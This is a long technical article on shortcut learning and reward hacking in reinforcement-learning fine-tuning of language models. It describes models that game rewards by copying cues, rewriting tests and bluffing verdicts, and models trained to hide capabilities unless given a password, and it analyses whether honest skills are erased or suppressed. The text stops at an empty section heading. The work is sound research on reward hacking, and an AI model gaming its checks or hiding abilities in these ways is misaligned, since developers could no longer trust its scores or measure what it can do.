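# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning fine-tuning and its effect on existing model capabilities

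## What a shortcut is, and what it would mean for a skill to be lost

Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a failure in which a language model, trained further for reward, learns to earn that reward through an incidental cue or a loophole instead of by doing the task. A model might answer a set of maths problems correctly because each problem's number happens to equal its answer, or pass a set of programming tests by rewriting the tests. Such a model gets an excellent score on the measure its developers track during training.

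The model usually had some ability at the task before fine-tuning. For example, it might already have been able to solve half of the problems by working them out. Whether it keeps that ability is a separate question from whether it has learned a shortcut. The ability might be gone, or it might be intact but no longer show up in the answers. It might also stay at its earlier level because training that could have improved it reinforced the shortcut instead. The difference matters because a hidden skill may return with a change of prompt, whereas developers would have to teach a destroyed one again.

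### How the training works

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, which comes later, the training program gives the model a prompt, samples several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It then samples again from the changed model. The program doesn't give the model a correct solution to copy, so training can only strengthen shortcuts or sound solutions that the model already produces, at least occasionally, on its own.

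In the older and better-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the second model with an automatic check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks. Training maximises the score from the check minus a penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the original but does not prevent it. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original's.

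Scores then have to become updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing answers to the same question with one another. For each question the program samples a group of answers (64 in the original work), scores them, and computes for answer *i* an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

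In a group of eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With seven right and one wrong, each right answer gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages for questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero.

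The formula uses only the scores. An answer that reaches the correct number by algebra and one that copies it from the prompt get the same advantage if both score 1. Basic GRPO also assigns that advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so the update strengthens the written working along with the result, whether or not the working produced the result. Once a shortcut brings every answer in the group to full marks, the reward gives no further direction on that question. The gradient starvation hypothesis builds on this, proposing that a strategy that already earns the reward leaves little training signal for improving another.

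GRPO and RLVR are often used together but are separate choices. *Tulu 3* used verifiable rewards with an older algorithm called PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model.

### Cues, shortcuts and reward hacking

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. Its contribution was largely to argue that "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", terms already used in machine learning, were the same phenomenon as "unintended cue learning" in psychology. A later survey of language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds "spurious correlation" and many named biases to the synonyms, but it covers models that pick up patterns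 from examples in a prompt, without reward training.

A *cue* is a feature of the prompt or environment that correlates with reward in training but is not part of what the task requires. For example, most photographs of cows have grass in them, so image classifiers can use grass as a cue for cows, but those that rely on it fail when the cow is on a beach. A *shortcut* is a strategy that earns reward through a cue or loophole without doing the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pupil who learns a history chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understands it, because the exam is multiple choice. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a program that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing.

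Other papers use the term more loosely. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, for instance, apply "reward hacking" to any exploitation of shortcuts in place of the intended task. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a shortcut can exist without a flawed reward. If the problem number gives away the solution, for example, the model's answer is correct and should pass the check. The fault is in the prompts, so repairing the checker would not help, and a developer who audited only the checker would miss it. This case is an exception to a common view of RLVR, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that its only failure mode is an answer that passes the check without being correct.

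*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, describes hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while "actively degrading or bypassing the intended objective". The difference between degrading and bypassing matters for an existing skill, because a model that only bypasses a skill still has it.

Geirhos and colleagues did not have to separate the two, because the networks in their central examples had no earlier skill. In one demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. If a fine-tuned language model falls to guessing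 in the same kind of test, we cannot conclude that it never learned the skill, since it may well have had it before fine-tuning. They also warn against inferring an underlying ability from performance on a dataset, such as a high score when the cue is present. It is also a mistake to infer from a low score without the cue that the skill is absent.

### Five outcomes for an existing skill

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, pointed out that what it takes for a model to have a skill is less settled than everyday use of the word suggests. At a minimum, one has to specify a set of test problems, a criterion of success, and conditions such as the wording of the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives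 good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the skill, so it could ask for a professional translation but not include a French–English dictionary. They conclude that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

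An existing skill is a task the model could do at some measured rate before RL fine-tuning. Five things can happen to it.

*Erasure* means that retraining restores the skill no faster than it would produce the skill in a model that never had it. One would expect erasure if the new strategy took over parameters or internal features that the old skill needs (severe capacity competition). *Suppression* means that the skill stops appearing in outputs, but prompting, repeated sampling or brief retraining can bring it back. *Arrested improvement* means that the skill stays at its old level, although the same training without the cue would have raised it. A *parallel shortcut* is one that the model learns alongside the existing skill, and the skill still works when the cue is absent.

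The remaining possibility is *no change*, where the model uses the cue no more than before training and still solves as many problems without it. A high score with the cue present does not rule this out, because some models follow a cue without being trained to. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, produced shortcut answers just by putting "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and the correct solution in front of a problem.

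These outcomes can overlap. Arrested improvement normally comes with a parallel shortcut, since the model is getting reward from something other than the skill. The two can be told apart only by how far the skill would have improved without the cue. A model may also keep its skill on easy problems and lose it on hard ones.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems before training, whether or not the prompt contains a stray number. Its developers then run RL on prompts in which the stray number is always the answer. Afterwards, the model solves 95% of comparable problems when the number is present. The natural next step is a cue-removal test, which measures the model on the same problems with the number removed.

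Suppose the model solves 60% without the number. It may have learned a parallel shortcut and kept the old skill intact. But ordinary training on the same problems might have brought it to 80%, in which case the cue prevented 20 points of improvement. The average can also stay the same if the model has lost the ability to solve some problems and learned to solve as many others.

A drop from 60% to 40% is a net loss of a third of the former successes. Partial erasure of the skill would explain it, but so would a habit of writing very short answers, which the model picked up while the stray number made working unnecessary. A single prompt telling the model to reason at length might undo that habit. The model may also go through the working and then give a number that the working does not support. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) illustrates the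 general point with an agent that fails to find a reward in a 3D environment, which could be due to poor memory, poor navigation, or not understanding that hidden objects still exist.

A model that solves only 5% of the problems may still have the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. They hid the skill with supervised training on examples, not RL, so the result shows that near-total suppression is possible but not how often a shortcut causes it. The test format also matters. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so a model that scored 5% would have to be avoiding the right answers, which it could hardly do without information about which ones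 are right.

Regardless of the prompt, the 5% is also ambiguous because it is an average over problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success on each problem, and separates problems where that probability is practically zero from those where it is high enough for the model to succeed within a feasible number of attempts. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 5%. If we sample 64 answers per problem and count a problem as solved when any of them is right (pass@k with k = 64), the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. The first model then reaches 96%, while the second stays at 5%.

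### What each outcome predicts

Several measurements besides accuracy can help distinguish the outcomes. Pass@k can reveal a skill that has become rare in the outputs. Telling the model to ignore incidental features and solve the problem tests whether the skill is still available on request. Researchers can also train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's internal activity to see whether they can read off a quantity the task requires, such as an intermediate result. Relearning speed is the number of examples or training steps the model needs to regain its old accuracy.

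| Outcome | Accuracy without the cue | Pass@k without the cue | Instruction to solve the task properly | Internal probes | Speed of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Near zero, or at chance | No better than a model that never had the skill | No effect | Task quantities that were readable before training no longer are | No faster than a model that never had the skill |
| Suppression | Below the untrained model | Near the untrained model once k is large | Often restores some or all of the skill | Task quantities still readable | Fast, sometimes from a few examples |
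| Arrested improvement | Equal to the untrained model, below one trained without the cue | About equal to the untrained model | Little effect when the cue is absent | Similar to the untrained model | Nothing to relearn; further training without the cue should raise accuracy |
| Parallel shortcut (nothing forgone) | At least equal to the untrained model, and equal to one trained without the cue | About equal to a model trained without the cue | Little effect when the cue is absent; may switch the model to the task when it is present | Both the cue and the task quantities readable | Nothing to relearn |
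| No change | Equal to the untrained model, as is accuracy with the cue | Equal to the untrained model | Same effect as on the untrained model | Same as the untrained model | Nothing to relearn |

Pass@k can mislead in two ways. At large k, it rewards guessing. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, a model that picks at random gets at least one of 64 attempts right on about 47% of problems. Pass@k may also fail to register improvement. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k on two maths benchmarks, and takes this to mean that training made the model give correct answers more often when those answers were already among its samples. This is an early result from one seven-billion-parameter model. If it holds elsewhere, a halt in improvement could show up in ordinary accuracy but not in pass@k.

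An instruction may fail to bring out a skill only because it is badly worded, so this failure is weak evidence that the skill was erased. Probes can wrongly suggest that a skill remains, because a quantity that a researcher can read from the model's activity may not affect its answer.

Relearning speed matches the definition of erasure most closely, but it is the hardest of the five to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that when fine-tuning restores a behaviour, it is often unclear whether the training uncovered a hidden capability or added a new one. Twenty examples may be enough to teach the task to any model of that size. Interpreting the number therefore requires comparing it with how many examples a model without the skill needs, and an otherwise similar pretrained model that never had the skill is rarely available.

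### Two comparisons

Much of the table refers to the untrained model, and some of it to a model trained without the cue. The second of these is the *clean-RL control*: the same starting model, given the same RL training on the same problems, with the cue or loophole taken out. A study needs both. Write U for the accuracy of the untrained model, S for the model trained with the cue and C for the clean-RL control, all of them tested without the cue. Then

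C − S = (C − U) + (U − S)

The first bracket is the improvement that the shortcut model missed, and the second is the skill that it lost. In the invented example, where the control scores 80%, a shortcut model that scores 60% trails it by 20 points but has lost no skill. A shortcut model that scores 40% trails by 40 points, of which 20 are missed improvement and 20 are lost skill. Someone who compares each model only with the control sees a deficit in both cases but can't tell how much of it is lost skill.

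Comparing only with the untrained model has a different problem, which is that it can't separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of RL training in general. Suppose that accuracy falls from 60% to 50% over the training. If the clean-RL control also falls to 50%, the RL training lowered the score and the cue did not contribute. The control also helps interpret measurements inside the model. Deng and colleagues found that the main directions of the parameter updates shifted substantially more in reward-hacking runs than in clean ones. Without the clean runs, nobody could tell whether the amount of shifting was unusual.

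In one setting, Zhang and colleagues gave each maths problem an index number equal to its answer and trained small models with GRPO. They had first trained what they call a non-hacking model on clean data, and they continued the hinted training until its reward exceeded the clean model's, so the two runs may have differed in length. The hinted model did well with the index but worse than the non-hacking model when the index was missing or misleading, and they conclude that such a model "loses its reasoning ability". This result compares the hinted model with the clean one (C − S), but a claim of loss requires comparing it with the original model (U − S). For that, they would have had to run the same test on the original model before any RL.

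The paper's definition of a shortcut answer, one that is right with the hint and wrong without it, also adds some noise. If answers are sampled at random, a model that ignores the hint and solves a given problem 60% of the time will still produce that pattern in 24% of paired attempts (0.6 × 0.4).

One transcript that Zhang and colleagues print also fits poorly with erasure. In a class of 93 pupils, 70 take maths, 54 take a foreign language, and everyone takes at least one. The question is how many take only maths. Without the hint, the trained model correctly works out that 31 take both and 39 take only maths. It repeats the 39 several times, then appeals to the options "typically provided in such problems", though the question offered none, and gives 28 as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as a loss of genuine reasoning, since the model made up a hint. But the transcript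 contains the correct reasoning, and the model went wrong in moving from its working to the final answer. Suppression is the better description for this problem, though we cannot tell from one hand-picked transcript how many of the model's other errors are of the same kind.

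## Theory: how a rewarded shortcut takes the training signal

When a model succeeds by one route, it has little left to learn from. This idea, called gradient starvation, is older than RL fine-tuning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term in a study of small networks that learn to sort labelled examples into two classes.

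### Gradient starvation in supervised learning

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of P, the probability the network gives to the right class. The gradient of this loss determines how far each parameter moves, and for a single example it is proportional to 1 − P. This factor is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.01 when P is 99%. It is the same whichever feature produced the confidence, so once one feature is enough to classify an example with high confidence, that example adds almost nothing to the learning of its other features.

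Tachet des Combes and colleagues worked this out for a class in which every example has feature x₁ and only a fraction λ also has feature x₂. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so x₂ is just as reliable as x₁ where it is present. Training stops when the network gives every member of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They proved that, at that point, the network's confidence in an example that has only x₂ is at most

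1 / (1 + e^(−λL)), where L = ln((1 − δ)/δ)

If 10% of the examples have x₂ and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. If 1% have it, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps on classes that a straight boundary can separate. It also assumes that each hidden neuron initially responds to only one class, and that x₁ starts far enough ahead of x₂. Under these assumptions, the network's weight on x₂, the starved feature, grows throughout training, but too slowly.

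They also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They conclude that brightness kept the network from learning all the other features. But the network could also have failed this test if it had learned other features, such as whiskers, and brightness outweighed them.

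*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines the idea. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if strengthening *i* in the data lowers the trained network's response to *j*. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. The definition compares networks at the end of different training runs, so it doesn't imply that the response to *j* falls during any single run.

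Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that the network cannot become extremely confident on the strength of one feature. They tested it on images of digits whose colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, one with the penalty scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. The penalised network had still learned the colour cue. On blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, exactly like the ordinary network, but it had learned the shapes of the digits as well. (They tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so 68.4% is probably optimistic.)

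Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a network that learns from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. They think the harm is that once the network learns to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

People sometimes loosely call this idea "gradient dominance". In optimization theory, however, that term refers to an unrelated condition, which requires the squared size of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of how far the loss is above its minimum.

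The networks in these proofs start with neither feature. If a language model already has a skill, however, starvation would prevent the skill from improving further but would not remove it.

### A model with two strategies

RL fine-tuning compares answers by reward instead of comparing them with labels, but a similar factor appears. Suppose a language model uses the shortcut with probability p, and the shortcut always pays 1. Otherwise the model tries to solve the problem honestly, which pays 1 with probability q and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is

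J = p + (1 − p)q

To see how training changes the two probabilities, write each as a logistic function of its own parameter: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training moves each parameter in proportion to the derivative of J:

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(1 − q)

dJ/ds = (1 − p)q(1 − q)

In the second line, 1 − p is the share of answers in which the model attempts the problem. The model can learn to solve problems better only from those answers. The table gives the values for a skill with a 30% success rate.

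| Shortcut use (p) | Signal for the shortcut (dJ/dz) | Signal for the skill (dJ/ds) | Answers solved honestly, (1 − p)q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.0105 | 1.5% |

When the model uses the shortcut in 95% of its answers, the training signal for the skill is a twentieth of what it would be without the shortcut. In this analysis the skill then barely improves, but it doesn't get worse, because dJ/ds is never negative. Starvation can therefore explain why a skill stops improving, but a drop below its starting level needs another explanation, such as interference through parameters that the skill and the shortcut share.

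The last column, by contrast, falls because the model attempts fewer problems honestly. It still solves 30% of those it does attempt. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. When correctness is measured while the exploit is still available, it can fall in this way even if the skill is fully intact.

The skill can also starve the shortcut of training signal. The shortcut's signal contains the factor 1 − q, so it is small when the model solves nearly every problem honestly. The ratio of the skill's signal to the shortcut's is q/p, so whichever has the higher probability gets the stronger signal. Moya and colleagues give a condition for exploits to make up a growing share of the rewarded answers, which in this model becomes p > q(1 − q). If the skill succeeds 30% of the time, the shortcut's share initially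 grows only if the shortcut already appears in more than 21% of answers.

Numerical solutions of the equations depend heavily on the starting point. If the shortcut starts at 5% and the skill at 30%, the shortcut has reached only about 7% when the skill reaches 95%. If the shortcut instead starts at 50%, the skill has reached about 74% when the shortcut reaches 95%. The same amount of training without a shortcut would have raised the skill to about 98%, so the shortcut prevented about 24 points of improvement.

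A real shortcut that starts out rare may do better than it does in this model, which gives each strategy one parameter. A habit such as copying a number from the prompt may work on every problem, while honest solving may need different knowledge for each. Training would then reinforce the shortcut consistently across the whole training set.

Starvation also depends on training being finite, because it concerns how far each strategy gets in the steps that developers actually run. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) takes as its baseline a known result about the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty. At that optimum, all rewarded answers to a prompt have become more likely by the same factor, so the ratio of shortcuts to honest successes stays the same as in the original model, and only failures have become rarer. A model that began with 5% shortcuts and 28.5% honest successes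 would keep that ratio, and it would succeed more often than before when it attempted a problem.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a case of starvation without a planted cue. The starting model scored 0.731 on held-out test items. After 150 training steps with an exact check of the reasoning process, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. A reward for the final outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and the true score ended at 0.714, within the reported uncertainty of the starting score. Because this reward did not distinguish good reasoning from bad, the model finished about 16 points lower than it did with the process check, but it lost little or none of its existing skill.

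### What GRPO adds

GRPO replaces the expected reward with a comparison inside each group of answers. For the model in the last row of the table, each answer fails with probability 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. With groups of eight, all the answers succeed in 75% of groups, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining groups contain exactly one failure.

These are the groups from the earlier example, where each success gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same pattern in real training runs, where most advantages shrank towards zero as accuracy rose, while the few remaining failures received increasingly large penalties.

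In the two-strategy model the shortcut never fails, so only honest attempts can fail. Consider a group with seven shortcuts and one honest attempt. If the honest attempt succeeds, all eight answers have the same reward and its advantage is zero. If it fails, its advantage is −2.65. At a 30% success rate its expected advantage is 0.7 × (−2.65), or about −1.85, while that of each shortcut is about +0.26. Training therefore makes honest attempts rarer, which is one way a shortcut can suppress the honest strategy.

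It is less clear whether the penalty also damages the ability to solve problems. If training could penalise failure alone, the penalty would raise q, because a lower chance of failing means a higher chance of succeeding. But GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If a failed solution defines the variables properly, sets up the right equation and makes an arithmetic slip in the last line, the update makes all of those steps less likely. Successful honest solutions in the same group would normally make the sound steps more likely again, but when the seven successes are all shortcuts, none of them contains those steps. GRPO could therefore weaken honest reasoning itself, although this is inferred from the update rule rather than shown by experiment.

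A correct honest solution can receive the same penalty if the reward has a second component. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when other components put its total below the group's average. Suppose all eight answers are right, but the seven shortcuts each earn an extra 0.01 for being short. The honest answer gets −2.65, exactly as if it had been wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference. (The small constant in the denominator hardly changes this unless the bonus is about as tiny as the constant.)

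The same division can help establish a shortcut. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the probability of a right answer into a part from reasoning and a part from everything else, such as lucky guesses, with a formula of the same form as J above. In a group of sixteen answers with only one right, the right answer gets an advantage of 3.87, however the model reached it. If the model can hardly ever solve the problem, that answer probably came from a guess or a shortcut. According to the paper, this effect should be small in mathematics with open answers, where guessing rarely works. It could be larger if a cue gives away the answer, because the model could then be right without reasoning.

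### Evidence on negative advantages

Research on ordinary GRPO supports part of the argument about shared steps. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each maths question from each of three small models, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured the change in the probability of the right answers. Some right answers became only slightly more probable and others became less probable, which the paper calls lazy likelihood displacement.

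They then repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. The right answers gained much more probability on average, and several times more for many questions. The smallest gains under standard GRPO occurred where the answers marked wrong were almost right, or were right but in the wrong format. According to their mathematical analysis, this happens because a penalty on a wrong answer affects a right one more when the model's internal states are similar while it writes the two.

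*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools, and finds that wrong answers do more harm when the model gave them a low probability. This could make the problem worse once the model mostly uses a shortcut, because honest attempts are then improbable. But none of these experiments involves a shortcut, so they show only that one step in the argument is plausible.

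Negative advantages also appear to be useful. When Deng and colleagues trained a model with only positive advantages, it performed 1.3% worse on average than with standard GRPO, even though positive-only updates had helped the right answers more in the single-step test. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also argues against discarding wrong answers, and proposes reducing the penalty on particular tokens in them.

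*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports that giving less weight to right answers, so that penalties dominated, produced better pass@k than standard GRPO and matched the original model even at 256 samples per problem. Giving right answers more weight reduced the variety of the model's answers and did not improve performance. Penalties on wrong answers may therefore preserve alternatives that training would otherwise suppress, although the paper also warns that this weighting risks a collapse late in training. The effect on an honest skill probably depends on what the penalised answers have in common with the model's good solutions, and on whether the group contains any of those solutions to offset the penalty.

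### How to test the account

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the account by changing how much reward honest solutions can earn. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns a reward of b, even when the program has a bug. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff, and looking for a failing input is the honest attempt. They also built a logic task with the same structure, and a version for school maths in which "I don't know" is the safe answer.

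If q is the success rate of honest attempts, r the reward for a correct solution and b the reward for a bluff, the average update favours honest attempts over bluffs when qr is greater than b. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with qr/b above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. In the two-strategy model both rewards are 1, so the ratio is q and the update always favours the shortcut. One experiment with coding models capped the reward for correct solutions, which changes the same ratio by limiting r.

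Their control, which they call the lottery, tests starvation directly. Honest verdicts received the reward r at random, with probability equal to the original model's success rate, whether or not the supporting work was valid. The average reward at the start was the same as with a real check, but improving did not increase it. In two logic runs under the lottery where the model kept attempting problems to the end, its success rate started and finished at 77%, while runs with a real check reached 86–87%. As the two-strategy model predicts, the skill neither improved nor decayed when improvement went unrewarded.

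Rewarding improvement also affected which strategy the models settled on. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing, while five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again and two were undecided. The checked models could recover because their attempts improved before bluffs had replaced them.

The collapsed runs contained too few honest attempts to measure the skill reliably, so Bottman and Oblomkov took a probe they had fitted before RL and applied it to ten collapsed models. Given a random pair of problems, one of each kind, the probe ranked them in the right order 92–99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction they had stopped reporting, which fits suppression better than erasure. This result does not show that the models could still write a valid justification.

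Another test is to mix in prompts without the cue. If a fraction f of the prompts lack it, and the model attempts those problems honestly, the signal for the skill becomes

[f + (1 − f)(1 − p)] × q(1 − q)

If a fifth of all prompts lack the cue and the model uses the shortcut on 95% of the rest, this is about 0.05 instead of 0.0105. If starvation is the cause, even a modest share of prompts without the cue should restart improvement. If the skill kept falling, something else would have to be responsible.

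Clean prompts may also suppress the shortcut. Li and colleagues trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When only one problem accepted a given wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% to 2.5% of rewarded answers, and accuracy rose from 44% to 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it made up an average of 16% of rewarded answers, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy reached only 84%. At high learning rates, the share of wrong answers rose even when only one problem accepted a given wrong answer.

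The difference arises because when an answer fails on one problem, the network also becomes less likely to give it on others. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. A shortcut that the model tries only when the cue is present would largely escape this pressure, since it would never fail on a clean prompt. Training on clean prompts could then keep improving the skill while the shortcut persisted.

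Changing the normalization would test the more speculative claim that penalties on failed attempts weaken honest reasoning. A lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 under standard GRPO, −0.875 if the mean is subtracted without dividing, and zero if negative advantages are masked. If the penalties cause the damage, accuracy without the cue should fall most under standard GRPO and least with masking. If starvation is the only cause, accuracy should not fall in any of the three cases.

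Normalization also affects how quickly the shortcut spreads, so researchers would need to compare runs at the same level of shortcut use, not just after the same number of steps. Bottman and Oblomkov ran GRPO without this normalization. They calculate that restoring it would help honest attempts survive in one of their logic models, because r would only have to match b instead of exceeding it by about 30%.

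## Theory: limited capacity, shared parameters and drift from the original model

Gradient starvation can keep a skill from improving, but it cannot push it below its starting level. Two other accounts predict that the skill will get worse. On the capacity account, the model does not have room for both the shortcut and the skill. On the interference account, training changes parameters that the skill also uses, even though the model may have plenty of room for both. Researchers who study forgetting have also looked for a measure of how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point, since that might predict the loss whatever its mechanism.

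### Competition for capacity

Capacity competition means that no setting of the model's parameters allows both full use of the shortcut when the cue is present and the old success rate when it is absent. If this happens, the damage should shrink as models get larger, because a larger model has more room for both. It should grow with the complexity of the shortcut, since a rule such as "copy the problem number" needs very little capacity, while a memorized list of answers needs more with every entry. The damage should also persist however developers balance the gradients, for example by mixing in prompts without the cue, because rebalancing only changes which parameter setting training reaches, and by assumption none allows both.

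A general shortage of capacity looks unlikely, based on a rough estimate. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about two bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, while a memorized list of 10,000 three-digit answers needs about 100,000 bits. Even if the model were full, the list would displace only about 0.0006% of its contents, and that is unlikely to be the part the model uses for algebra.

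The two-bit figure comes from synthetic datasets and very long training, so it is only a guide. A model could also run short of something other than storage, for example if the skill and the shortcut both depend on the same few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). This narrower version of the capacity explanation is harder to rule out, but anyone who proposes it should say which component is the bottleneck.

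In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how model size affects ordinary forgetting. They taught chemistry questions to models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of all three sizes lost those abilities as they improved at chemistry, and the trade-off was similar at each size. This is only weak evidence against the capacity account, because earlier studies cited in the paper found less forgetting in larger models, and because this test used SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

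### Interference between gradients

Interference requires only that the two behaviours share parameters. Let J be the expected reward on prompts with the cue and Q the success rate on prompts without it. A training step on cued prompts changes the parameters by η∇J, where η is the learning rate and ∇J is the gradient, the list of how fast J rises with each parameter. To first order, the success rate without the cue then changes by

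ΔQ ≈ η (∇Q · ∇J)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on cued prompts also improves the skill, and if it is negative, the skill gets worse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* calls these two effects on earlier tasks "backward transfer" and "forgetting".

Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and ∇Q = (1, 2).

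| Gradient on cued prompts (∇J) | Inner product with ∇Q | Change in success without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | +4 points |
| (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | None |
| (2, −3) | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4 points |

The first parameter might control how carefully the model reads numbers in the prompt, which helps with both kinds of prompt. The second might control how much working the model writes. In the last row, training reduces the working because the shortcut works better without it, and the skill gets worse.

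The model had enough capacity to avoid this loss. With the same gradients as in the last row, a step along (2, −1) would have raised the cued reward by 7 points and left the skill unchanged. Training instead followed the gradient of the cued reward, (2, −3), which raised that reward by 13 points and lowered the skill by 4. If the developers add uncued prompts with equal weight, the step becomes (2, −3) + (1, 2) = (3, −1), which raises the cued reward by 9 points and the skill by 1. In a model that had run out of capacity, the two gradients would end up pointing in opposite directions, and no step would improve both.

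In the two-strategy model used earlier to explain starvation, the shortcut and the skill each had their own parameter, so the model could not show interference. In a real network, the inner product could become negative because GRPO penalizes sound steps in honest attempts that fail.

The formula describes a single small step. Over thousands of steps both gradients change, so training that starts out harmless can become harmful later. Most developers also use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, so a careful measurement would take the inner product of ∇Q with the actual update. In a closely related measurement on a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most increase errors on an old task. Updates that changed the network's outputs more on the new task also tended to align more closely with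 that direction. Researchers could do the same for a shortcut by comparing updates from cued prompts with the gradient on uncued ones.

### How many parameters RL changes

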